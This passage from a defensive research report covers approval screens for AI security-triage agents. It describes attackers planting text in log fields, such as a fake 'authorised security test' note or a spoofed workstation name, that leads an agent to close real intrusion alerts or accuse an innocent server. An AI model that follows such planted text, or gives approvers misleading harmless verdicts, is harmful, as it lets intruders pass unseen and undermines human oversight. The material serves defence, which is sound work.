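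For closing an alert, the card is emptier still. Microsoft records the closure of an incident as a change of status, with a classification, a more specific determination and a comment in free text. In case A, a trusted card might look like this:

| Line on the card | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Action | Close one alert |
| Alert | 60417, possible command injection on a web server |
| Status | Changes from new to resolved |
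| Classification | False positive |
| Comment to be saved (AI-written, not verified) | "Authorised security test" |

Isolating a machine changes how it works, so an accurate card can describe the harm the isolation may do. Closing an alert changes only a record, and the harm comes from the intruder, who doesn't appear in the command. The classification is the agent's verdict, though it looks like a fact about the alert. Trusted rendering guarantees only that the card copies that verdict correctly.

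An exact copy of a command can tell an approver very little, as the samples in Microsoft's documentation show. An example in *Batch update alerts* resolves two alerts as false positives, yet gives malware as the determination. Another Microsoft example resolves an incident as a true case of malware with the comment "pen testing", the trade's term for an authorised attack and the claim the attacker makes in case A. These samples only illustrate the format, but a trusted card would reproduce either one faithfully, and the approver still wouldn't know whether the malware was real or whether anyone had authorised a test.

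In the earlier worked example, approvers who read only the summary let 7.2 of 20 attacks through. Adding a trusted card to every closure would not change that number, because the planted text didn't change what the closure would do and the card would show no discrepancy. The approver could find a reason to refuse only if the screen also showed the evidence.

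## How can the screen set the evidence beside the recommendation?

A SOC can add an evidence panel to the approval screen and have ordinary software fill it from stored records. In case B, the panel would show that the failed logins came from an outside address, next to the agent's claim that they came from the payroll server. In case A, it would show that the only support for "authorised security test" is text the attacker sent. No SOC product or published study seems to combine all the parts described here, but researchers have built and tested several of them separately.

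*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers a useful standard for such a panel. It counts a passed check as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, no matter how the model answers. By that standard, confirming that the browser description in case A mentions a security test does not count as evidence.

### Facts from a fixed query

The panel's basic facts should come from a query that the SOC wrote in advance and that starts from the alert's identifier. It might fetch:

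- the alert and the events that triggered it
- other alerts from the past 24 hours on the same machine, account or address
- the inventory entry for each machine and address
- any entry in the test schedule or change calendar that covers the time of the alert

If the model chose the query, any mistake it had made about the source would also determine which records the approver sees. In case B, an agent that had misidentified the payroll server as the source would search for that server's records, and the panel would fill with genuine records that don't show where the logins came from. The fixed query could also retrieve the wrong records if it looked up machine names that an outsider had typed into a user-name field, so it should follow only values that the company's own systems observed.

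In an example from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an organiser checks a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement before the conversation starts, so that the model's answers can't influence the list, and then draws one at random to check in each round. If one requirement out of 20 is broken, five draws will miss it with probability (1 − 1/20)⁵, or 77%. A SOC can use software to check the whole list on every alert instead of sampling, but the list still protects only against problems that someone thought to include.

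Working analysts seem to need help finding context. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six real cases from their own SOC. The analysts judged 83% of the alarms correctly, but only 39% of their explanations gave the real cause. Some complained of missing information even though they had the tools to find it. In one case, the company's own vulnerability scanner had set off the alarms. This closely resembles the cover story in case A, except that here the explanation was true. The researchers classed the case as trivial for an analyst who knew the scanner's entry in the asset database, and as a relevant alarm for one who didn't. A panel could fetch that entry automatically.

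The agent can still search more widely in its own investigation. Canale compared a model that received a fixed package of evidence, with up to 25 events and details from the company's inventories, with an agent that chose its own searches. With Gemini 4, the searching agent kept 41% of all simulated attacks in the analysts' queue, compared with 37% for the fixed package, but let through nearly three times as many false alarms. With Flash-Lite, searching raised the share from 30% to 47% and false alarms from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. The extra searches evidently find some useful evidence, so the panel should also show their results, in a separate area labelled as the agent's selection.

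### Linking each claim to a stored value

Next, the agent attaches a record identifier and a field name to each claim in its summary. Software fetches that field, displays the stored value next to the claim and checks whether the two match. LevelBlue's Windows demonstration, which resembles case B, shows what this comparison of summary and record can catch:

| Field | Stored value | Value in the summary |
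| --- | --- | --- |
| Workstation name | LEET | PAYROLL |
| Source address | 127.0.0.1 | 1.3.3.7 |
| Account name | "Administrator", then about 100 characters of instructions | Administrator |
| Account domain | An instruction not to reveal the changes | None specified |
| Source port | 1337 | 1337 |

A simple program could find the four discrepancies without understanding any of the text, so the planted instructions couldn't influence it.

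*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a checker that gives each verdict a receipt listing the evidence that supports it, though it was designed to grade personal-assistant agents. Each claim includes the location of its source. Software fetches the source, rejects the claim if it can't retrieve anything, and compares exact values mechanically. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage.

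The researchers tested several checkers on 637 pairs of agent runs, each with one faulty run and one sound run:

| Checker | What it reads | Faulty runs caught | Sound runs wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autorubric | The agent's final answer | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with the log | The answer and the full log of the agent's actions | 84% | 13% |
| Sauron | Selected parts of the log and the final state | 97% | 2% |

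When Autorubric read only the agent's answer, it flagged sound runs more often than faulty ones, so its warnings were worthless.

Access to the log mattered more than checks of individual claims. In a separate test, switching off all those checks lowered Sauron's score from 0.96 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Hiding the log lowered it to 0.81. The 97% can't be applied to a SOC because the faults included agents that failed or invented results, which is a different problem from an outsider writing the records.

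Other research systems enforce similar links. *Holmes* (2026), an agent that investigates floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a network, has to quote its evidence word for word from a fixed package. *TraceScope* (2026), which examines suspicious web addresses, must cite a specific resource to give a verdict. *EviSearch* (2026) extracts results from reports of clinical trials and reads each value again on the cited page. If the second reading doesn't reproduce the value, the system marks it as uncorroborated and sends it for review. Its screen highlights the value itself rather than the surrounding paragraph, and the same kind of highlighting would also suit long log entries.

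An exact quotation can still be incomplete or fail to support the model's claim. "Administrator" is an exact quotation from LevelBlue's record, but the model left out the suspicious text after it, so the panel should compare the whole field and flag partial quotations. The model could also back its claim about the payroll server by quoting the user-name field in case B, which does name that server. The SOC therefore has to decide in advance which fields can support each kind of claim. For example, a claim about where a login came from would need the source address.

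### Who could have written each field

In case A, the browser description really does contain the attacker's words about an authorised test, so a comparison with the record finds a perfect match. To expose the problem, the panel needs a label beside each field for who could have written it:

- the company's own system, from what it observed
- the company's staff
- an outsider
- unknown, which the panel should treat like an outsider

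*Poisoning the Watchtower* recommends showing where each field came from throughout the interface, but it didn't test a screen that does this. It lists browser descriptions, requested web addresses, request contents, domain-name lookups and attempted user names among the fields that attackers can set.

Some fields, such as the workstation name in a Windows login record, look more trustworthy than they are. Microsoft's *4776(S, F): The computer attempted to validate the credentials for an account* describes the equivalent field in a related record as showing the computer the attempt came from, so an engineer configuring the panel might reasonably label the workstation name as observed by Windows.

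That label would be wrong for logins that use NTLM, an older Windows login method. Microsoft's *Trustworthiness of Information in Audit Records* explains that Windows authenticates the user, not the workstation, and that NTLM doesn't send the workstation's name securely. Microsoft's specification *2.2.1.3 AUTHENTICATE_MESSAGE* shows that the name travels in the same login message as the user name. Eric's *Why don't I see the workstation name in logon events?*, a post on Microsoft's site, warns that hacking tools fill the workstation field with false values.

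An attacker in case B could therefore skip the planted instructions and give "PAYROLL-01" as the workstation name. The model would copy it accurately, and the panel would show a match. If the panel also labelled the name as observed by Windows, the approver would have good reason to believe a false accusation. The approver would know to look at the source address instead if the label were correct.

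Labels also have to change during an attack. Once an intruder controls a machine, they may be able to falsify everything it reports. *PECR* (2026), a design for ranking software flaws using network telemetry, notes that checking the identity of its sources doesn't help if an attacker has taken them over. In case A, if the attacker's commands may have run, the panel should stop treating the web server's later logs as reliable and look for records from elsewhere, such as the firewall.

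### When "harmless" counts as unsupported

Writer labels let the panel check a summary's claim that something is harmless. If an outsider could have written every field the summary cites, the panel should mark the claim as unsupported. *Poisoning the Watchtower* comes close to this rule by recommending that a model cite specific fields for any harmless verdict and recommend doing nothing only on explicit evidence that software can check. The added condition about who could have written the fields is a proposal that nobody seems to have tested.

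The rule treats harmless and hostile claims differently because someone who sends a web server a command has attempted an attack whether or not anything else in the request is true. The request is therefore good evidence against its sender. But an attacker can also write "this is a test", so a claim of innocence needs outside support. An accusation against a third party, as in case B, needs the same support.

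A panel for case A might look like this, with invented values:

| Item | Value | Who could have written it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Possible command injection | The SOC's detection software |
| Source address | 203.0.113.45 | The web server, from the connection |
| Requests | 37, each containing a command | The sender |
| Browser description | "Authorised security test…" (148 characters, expand to read) | The sender |
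| Test schedule | Searched, no entry for this time | The security team |
| Programs started on the server | No data, sensor offline since 01:50 | Not applicable |
| AI summary | "Scheduled security test. Recommend closing." **Unsupported: cites only text from the sender** | The language model |

The summary comes last so that the approver can form a view before reading the agent's. *EviSearch* uses this order for one of its models, which has to extract the values itself before it can see what two other models found. The system withholds the other answers until then, because an instruction not to look might fail. A SOC could likewise keep the summary collapsed until the approver has opened the evidence, though this would slow every decision.

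The model can get round the simplest version of the rule by adding a real but irrelevant citation. For example, it could cite both the browser description and the time of the request, which the server recorded itself. The claim would pass because one of the two fields is trustworthy, even though the time is not evidence that anyone authorised a test.

To close this gap, the SOC can list the record that each kind of explanation requires:

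| Reason for closing | Required record |
| --- | --- |
| Authorised security test | A schedule entry that covers the source address, the target and the time |
| Planned maintenance | A change ticket that staff approved before the alert and that names the machine |
| The company's own scanner | An inventory entry for the source address |
| Anything else | None available, so a person has to investigate |

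*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with requirements of this kind, though it diagnoses the behaviour of AI agents rather than network intrusions. Ordinary code, with no language model, fills in a card where every field carries the identifiers of the events behind it. Each type of conclusion has a list of events it must cite, and the system withholds any claim that lacks them. On 120 cases, the system got the whole diagnosis and its mandatory evidence right in 86%, 17.5 percentage points better than the best alternative. About 4% of its claims still lacked proper support.

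The requirements will sometimes delay a genuine test that nobody entered in the schedule. But the source address must also match, so an intruder who has read the schedule will find it harder to pass off their activity as a real test.

### The system before and after

The panel can also compare the state of the system before an action with its expected state afterwards. For the payroll server in case B, the "before" column might list its current connections and the next payroll run, while the "after" column would list only the connections that Defender keeps. Software can fill in the "after" column from a fixed description of what isolation does, without input from the agent.

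When the recommendation is to close an alert, the two columns would be almost identical. In case A, both would show that the attacker's address can reach the web server, so an approver may be less likely to see closing the alert as a safe default.

After the gateway acts, software should read the state again to confirm the result. Ying and colleagues record an attempted action separately from its outcome and never count a missing outcome as success. This matters in a SOC because an analyst who believes a machine is isolated may stop watching it.

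Sanayei and colleagues' tests included this kind of failure, in which the agent's actions changed nothing in the system. Sauron separated these runs perfectly from the sound ones. Two checkers that had the full log of the agent's actions but didn't compare it with the final state flagged the sound runs more often than the faulty ones. A third checker, which judged agents from the changes between snapshots of the system, also separated these runs perfectly, but it was barely better than chance across all the faults. Comparing states works well for finding failed actions but poorly for finding bad reasons for an action.

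### Running the model again without the outsider's text

A third comparison tests whether the recommendation depends on attacker-settable text. The SOC runs the model once on the full evidence and again with some or all of that text removed, then shows the approver both recommendations. If the model in case A recommends closing the alert only when the evidence includes the browser description, the approver learns that the attacker's words changed the recommendation.

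Researchers have used this method to protect agents from prompt injection. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays an agent's next decision four times, with the user's request intact or masked and the untrusted content original or cleaned. The replays have no real effects, so the system can safely compare the resulting actions. When *CausalArmor* (2026) finds planted text, it also removes the agent's earlier reasoning, since that reasoning may already reflect the attacker's instructions. A SOC would likewise have to start the second run without the agent's notes from the first.

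Canale's experiments are the closest published test on security alerts. The simulator could generate the same events with and without planted text, so any systematic difference in the models' verdicts came from the text. The experiments used this comparison to evaluate models, and no published study seems to have shown both verdicts to an approver.

One difficulty with using this method in a SOC is that removing all the attacker-settable text can also remove the attack. In case A, the attacker also wrote the requests that contain the commands, and without those requests the model might find nothing wrong. It would then recommend closing the alert both times, and the matching answers would look reassuring. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares similarly found that triage got worse after they removed suspicious text. A better version would keep whatever triggered the detection and remove one other field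 at a time.

But an attacker can repeat the cover story in several fields, so removing any one field changes nothing. In one of Canale's tests, the attacking model wrote its story into every field it controlled. The SOC would therefore need another run that removes all the fields except the part that triggered the detection.

Finally, models can change their answers for no visible reason. Canale found that Gemini 4 sometimes gave different verdicts on the same evidence, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. One alert with no planted text stayed open in the first run but was closed in another. A SOC would have to run each version of the evidence several times before blaming a difference in verdicts on the attacker.

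In Canale's tests, Gemini 4 took about six seconds per alert and cost at most about a cent. Running an alert eight times, once with the full evidence, once with each of six fields removed and once with all six removed, would cost about seven cents. Doing each run five times would cost about 36 cents, which is affordable for an important closure but adds up over thousands of alerts.

### What the summary left out

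Citations can't reveal an omission, because a summary can link every sentence to a genuine record and still leave out the attack. The panel has to start from the records and show whether the summary covers them.

The screen can list the records that the query retrieved but the summary didn't cite. In case B, these may include hundreds of nearly identical failed logins, which the panel should group, for example as "409 similar failed logins, none cited". A single uncited record of a different kind, such as a successful login from the same address, should have its own line. *HANSEL* (2026), which tested a screen showing the evidence behind web agents' answers, warns that a flat grid of evidence may not work for longer tasks.

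The screen should show detections that contradict the summary most prominently. If the detection software reported possible command injection and the summary omits it, software can flag the omission by comparing the list of detections with the list of claims. This would catch many of the summaries in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that left out the attack without calling it harmless.

Related alerts help too, because an attacker may not be able to plant text in all of them. Canale had a model write cover stories for seven attacks against a complete detection system. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but both attacks had also set off another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach. In three later simulations, however, the model's decisions left four attacks with no open alert.

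Missing data needs careful wording. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes agents that argue about an alert before reaching a verdict. One agent was 95% confident that seven successful mail logins within three minutes were an intrusion. Another pointed out that the collected evidence contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, which fitted a mail program reconnecting. The alert turned out to be harmless.

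The absence of failed logins is reassuring only if someone looked for them. The panel should therefore distinguish between "searched, none found", "not searched" and "search failed". Even then, it can't show events that no sensor recorded. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, which always produces the same diagnosis from the same recorded events but can't guarantee that the recording is complete.

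An attacker may also try to fill the panel with warnings. *PECR* notes that a source that keeps sending contradictory data can exhaust analysts, and it leaves per-source limits to future work. A SOC could group repeated contradictions by source, as with the uncited logins, so a thousand of them take up one line.

### Displaying hostile text safely

Raw log fields may contain text that an attacker designed for the approver's screen. If the panel treats a browser description as part of a web page, the attacker can include formatting that draws a green "verified" badge or hides the next row. *Poisoning the Watchtower* recommends escaping raw fields by default, converting special characters so that the browser displays them as text instead of acting on them.

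Evidence can still mislead after it has been escaped. Line breaks can make one field look like several records, and some invisible characters can reverse the order in which text appears. Others can carry a message that a model can read but a person can't see. The panel should show these characters as visible codes, keep each field inside its own box and mark letters from unexpected alphabets, since a Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin one. It should also disable links so that an approver can't accidentally open the attacker's website.

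The panel has to shorten long fields to fit the screen, but an attacker could hide instructions in the part that is cut off, for example by putting them after 200 harmless characters in a user name. The panel should show the beginning and end of a long field, give its total length and let the approver expand it. The check against the summary should always use the complete stored value.

The SOC can't rely on the logging system to keep fields short. LevelBlue notes that the web standard sets no maximum length for a browser description. The company also told Microsoft about the long user and domain names Windows recorded. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, Microsoft decided the issue didn't meet its threshold for an immediate fix.

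Displaying the evidence safely still lets the approver read the attacker's cover story, and a well-written one may persuade a person as easily as it persuades a model. The label showing who wrote the text should appear right beside it, not in a separate legend.

### Keeping what the approver saw

An approval should cover the evidence as well as the action. The gateway already computes a digest of the action, which ties the approval to that exact command. It can compute a second digest from the evidence, *e* = H(C(*E*)), where *E* is the list of records, values and labels on the panel, and C and H are the same standard form and digest function as before. The approver's signature then covers both digests.

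Just before acting, the gateway runs the fixed query again. If the new digest differs from *e*, the evidence has changed since the approver saw it. In case A, a record that arrives late might show that the web server started an unfamiliar program, which should reopen the decision to close the alert.

*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) discusses the same problem for companies that review new projects before approving them. If documents change during a review, the company has to decide whether to freeze one version, repeat the affected checks or reopen the decision. In a SOC, the choice should depend on the action. Isolating a machine is often urgent, so the gateway can act on the frozen evidence unless the new records contradict the reason for isolating it. Closing an alert can usually wait for another review.

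The gateway should reopen a decision only when the parts of the evidence that could change it are different, such as detections, source addresses and schedule entries. If every change reopened the decision, an attacker could send one failed login a minute and prevent the SOC from ever finishing. The gateway should therefore count repeated events as a group. It should also leave the time of the query out of the digest, since that always changes.

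A digest can prove that a record hasn't changed, but nobody can reconstruct the record from it, so the SOC also has to keep a copy of the evidence, ideally somewhere the agent can't edit. If the SOC keeps only the digest and the log platform deletes the records after 90 days, an investigator won't be able to see what the approver saw.

### Which parts already exist

Some parts of the panel are already in products, while others are only recommendations:

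| Part | Furthest stage reached |
| --- | --- |
| Links from the agent's answer to records | Commercial SOC products |
| Selected fields copied without a language model | Commercial SOC products |
| Raw logs attached to the agent's report | A university prototype, tried on eight real tickets by Banstola and colleagues |
| Automatic checks of cited values | Research systems outside SOCs, such as Sauron and *EviSearch* |
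| Missing evidence reported as insufficient | A research system for diagnosing agents, by Ying and colleagues |
| A second run without suspicious text | Research defences for general agents, such as *AgentSentry* |
| Writer labels and escaping | Recommendations, including those in *Poisoning the Watchtower* |
| The rule on harmless claims, and an evidence digest that reopens decisions | Proposals |

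The summary remains a risk even on a panel with all these parts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which tested an evidence screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, warns that people may come to rely on a screen's account of the evidence just as they relied on the agent's.

A SOC could get some of the panel's benefit by first adding just the source address and a lookup in the test schedule to an approval step like CrowdStrike's. Neither addition needs a language model.

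## Does showing the evidence lead to better decisions?

Showing the evidence led to better decisions in the closest experiment so far, although the participants weren't security analysts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an AI agent proposed. People who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. People who saw the full history behind each action approved 32.5% or 24.2%, depending on how the screen arranged the history.

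### One request on four screens

In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by putting unsummarised rows from the invoices in a file called report.csv. It then requests approval to send the auditor this file. The user has approved this auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request seems wrong. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

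Each participant used one of four screens:

- **Short description.** A brief account of the action.
- **Exact action.** The same, plus the tool's exact settings.
- **Full log.** The same, plus the user's original instructions and every recorded event in time order.
- **Cumulative Consent Ledger.** The same facts as the full log, arranged around the consequence of the action.

The ledger quotes the user's restriction at the top. Below it are the file's history and, beside that, a card with the exact action. Just above the buttons is a statement, based on both, that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver can open the records behind the statement. The screen gives no verdict, so the approver still has to decide whether that outcome would violate the restriction.

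To trace the file, a recorder outside the agent's control logs each action and its effects. When the agent writes a new file *z′* from inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the system gives the file at least all of their sources:

L(*z′*) ⊇ L(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ L(*zₖ*)

Here L(*z*) is the set of sources behind *z*. The new file inherits a source even if the agent copied nothing from it, so the system doesn't lose track of sensitive data. If the record has a gap, the system returns "unknown" instead of "allowed" or "violation".

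This rule would not work for a whole SOC summary. Most alerts include some text from an outsider, so the rule would list an outsider as a source for nearly every summary, and the approver would learn nothing from a warning about it. A SOC has to trace each claim to its source instead, as the panel described earlier does.

### More facts helped, but a better arrangement may not have

Twenty users saw each screen, and each user judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests. The gap in the table is the difference between the approval rates for the two kinds of request.

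| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Gap | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 points | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 points | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 points | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 points | 33.2 seconds |

With the extra facts, people became better at telling the two kinds of request apart, as the wider gap between the approval rates shows. If the facts had only made people more suspicious of everything, both rates would have fallen together.

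It is unclear whether people make better decisions with the ledger than with the full log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger probably saved about five seconds per decision. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with the full log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. The ledger's one-sentence explanation may be too short for a long chain of events.

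The result doesn't transfer easily to a SOC. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. The two screens with the most detail also let them compare each action with the user's written rule. In case A, closing the alert doesn't break any such rule, and the approver has to decide whether the stated reason is true.

Applying these approval rates to the earlier worked example, with 7.6 tampered summaries and 980 harmless alerts, gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff. Replacing the short description with the ledger would reduce the number of attacks that pass from 4.2 to 1.8, but increase the number of harmless alerts sent back from 82 to 139. It would also add 17 seconds per request, or nearly five hours of reading per 1,000 requests. Each additional attack stopped would therefore require about two more hours of reading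 and 24 more refusals of harmless alerts. That may be worthwhile, but analysts would probably be less alert than the volunteers, because fewer than 1% of their requests would be tampered with.

### The statement on the screen can be wrong

The volunteers' results also depend on the ledger's statements being correct. In practice, a software monitor has to find each consequence. Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately on 120 violations and 120 harmless actions. It caught 107 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. Among the harmless actions, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" for 2. It caught 95% of the violations visible in the request and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps.

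The monitor relies on complete records. When the researchers removed some telemetry, the monitor caught only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Blocking every "unknown" result then reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. Such gaps are common in a SOC, where a sensor may be offline or a record may have expired.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. This was tested on two small models, with 120 attack runs each. Blocking cut the number of runs in which an unauthorised action took place from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Automatic blocking may therefore do more than a better approval screen to stop clear violations of a written rule. The researchers suggest sending people the "unknown" cases and telling them what evidence is missing.

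They also call for a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements, to find out whether people would notice.

### A clearer display can make people surer of a wrong answer

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a redesigned display did not help people catch errors made by Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In the final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. For four answers, they saw the agent's usual log of steps and screenshots. For the other four, the screen also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

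Accuracy rose from 72.9% on the old screen to 77.1% on the new one, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The paper's averages for each type of judgement imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers on each screen. So the improvement came entirely from mistaken rejections of correct answers, which fell from two to none.

Confidence rose most when people accepted wrong answers, from an average of 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. There were only 11 such answers in each group, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The new screen did reduce the average time people took to catch an error, from 271 seconds to 230.

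One likely cause of the false confidence is that the screen presented the agent's claims as if they were checks. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting in its log, even if the report was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where the ledger's statements were correct, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. Nobody has compared the two kinds of display directly, but a SOC has good reason to let only independent software add a tick.

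An orderly account of the agent's steps can mislead people too. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 12 people judged answers using a flowchart, a short text with citations or a list of requirements. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list, though each design came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and some pointed to the evidence on the screen. In case A, the agent's steps could look just as reasonable, because it did read the log and find a note about a test.

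### People check when checking is cheap

Most early experiments found that people accepted an AI's wrong answers at least as often with explanations as without them, although researchers had hoped explanations would help people notice mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that this was because checking the explanation in many of those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task alone. For example, an AI might explain its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, which are no easier to judge.

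They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved more work, explanations led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Simpler explanations helped more, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

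The same reasoning suggests why an approver might skip a check. In the worked example, about 7.7 of every 1,000 harmless-looking summaries are false. If a check takes one minute and always detects a false summary, the approver spends 130 minutes on checks for each one found. If the screen shortens the check to ten seconds, this falls to 22 minutes. An intrusion would do far more harm than the loss of either amount of time, but the analyst has to spend that time now, with other alerts waiting, and may never hear about the attacks they miss.

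Checks can also become less effective when the AI's explanation appears beside the evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
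| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, but almost all of that benefit disappeared when an explanation came with them. (Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first row because the study used questions that most people get wrong.) The loss of that benefit supports hiding the agent's summary until the approver has looked at the evidence. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so a screen that flags contradictions may help.

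Many people never look at evidence that is one click away. Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. They checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, even though hovering over a citation counted as a check. Citations still raised their trust in the answers, even when the researchers had picked them at random. Neither group had much at stake, and analysts would probably be more careful. But a "view evidence" link might mainly reassure approvers, so the screen should already show the few facts that could change a decision.

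### What security staff do with evidence

Security analysts want evidence, but they want it to be brief. For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 security operations center (SOC) workers and interviewed 24. Many would accept output from a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. When first sorting alerts, they wanted the key indicators and next steps, and several skipped longer explanations.

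These are stated preferences, and the study didn't test decisions. They still suggest a risk in case A, where the false explanation is short, relevant and backed by a genuine log entry. The interviewees also wanted explanations to draw on knowledge of their own organisation. That preference is more useful here, and a lookup in the company's test schedule would meet it.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) did measure decisions. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation and one of four kinds of explanation. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% when they read its reasons in prose, 78% when the screen explained what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% when it showed the confidence first and the reasons on request.

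The design of an explanation therefore seems to affect how well people sort alerts. But every screen Rajhans tested included an explanation, none contained planted hostile text, and Rajhans didn't report how often people followed wrong advice. The prose reasons were the fastest to use, and the less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts at a real SOC hardly used the companion while it presented its search results as text, even though the text was correct. They ran only three tickets through it in the first four weeks. The researchers then had ordinary software capture a screenshot of each page the companion consulted. By the last four weeks of the study, analysts were using the companion for 48% of the SOC's tickets, though the researchers had made other changes by then.

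The screenshots worked because the model could write text but couldn't produce an image. A screenshot therefore proved that the lookup had happened, but not that the page was true. In case A, a screenshot of the web server's log would accurately show the attacker's note about a security test.

Judging by the study's figures, the analysts also agreed with the companion on all 38 alerts it called harmless. Nobody checked the verdicts independently, so the analysts may have been right every time. They did catch one web domain that the companion had invented, when an analyst asked where it had come from. An approver should likewise ask where the note in case A came from.

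The strongest result from professionals comes from another field, securities regulation. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes a system for detecting companies that exaggerate their use of AI. In a test with 14 analysts from two securities regulators, those who received the system's evidence reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the real cases and worked 43% faster, with no significant change in false alarms. The test is a useful parallel to a SOC because the companies under review, like attackers, have an interest in misleading the analyst.

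But the groups were tiny, and the paper describes them unclearly. According to the paper, 92.9% of the analysts who received the reports found them useful. That matches 13 of 14 people, but some of those 14 were supposed to work without the reports.

### When the attacker writes for the analyst

A serious objection to showing more evidence is that the attacker wrote part of it and can address the analyst directly. Attackers could do this long before SOCs used language models. Many analysts read logs in a terminal, a text window that acts on special codes hidden in the text. According to security advice from the SANS Internet Storm Center, these codes can change the colour of text or move the cursor. An attacker who gets them into a log can therefore change what the analyst sees. At the Black Hat security conference, STÖK demonstrated a ransomware advertisement inside a log file (*Weaponizing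 Plain Text*, 2023).

MITRE's standard list of software weaknesses includes this one under the name "ANSI injection". According to Tenable's *CVE-2023-32712*, attackers could put such codes into the log files of some versions of Splunk, a log platform. In the worst case, the codes could run a program on the computer of someone who opened the file in a vulnerable terminal and also took a further step. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a more recent case, from September 2026, in which text in a software project's name or version could hide other text on the screen.

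Showing the codes as plain characters stops these tricks, but an analyst may still believe a plausible lie. They may even find the cover story in case A more convincing in the log itself than in the agent's summary. An attacker can make a false record more convincing just by including relevant words, such as "authorised security test". In a test of evidence displays in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), one of eight participants remarked that evidence "feels more trustworthy" if its keywords match the question and answer.

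The objection is correct if the approver sees only records that the attacker could have written. A false test can look exactly like a real one in those records, and showing the approver more of the same log won't help.

The objection is much weaker for facts the attacker can't change. The test schedule in case A and the recorded source address in case B would contradict the false story however well the attacker wrote it. An analyst convinced by the story might still explain the contradiction away, for example by assuming someone forgot to schedule the test. No experiment has measured how often this happens.

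### An experiment with security staff

The experiment proposed earlier, in which working analysts judge a few tampered summaries among many honest ones, could settle the question if it also compared screens. It should begin with requests to close an alert, because these depend most on the stated reason. Each analyst would use one of four screens:

| Screen | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Summary | The agent's summary and an accurate card for the closure |
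| Summary and records | The same, plus the raw records and the test schedule |
| Summary and panel | The same facts, with each claim beside its source and labels for who could have written it |
| Panel alone | The same panel and card, without the summary |

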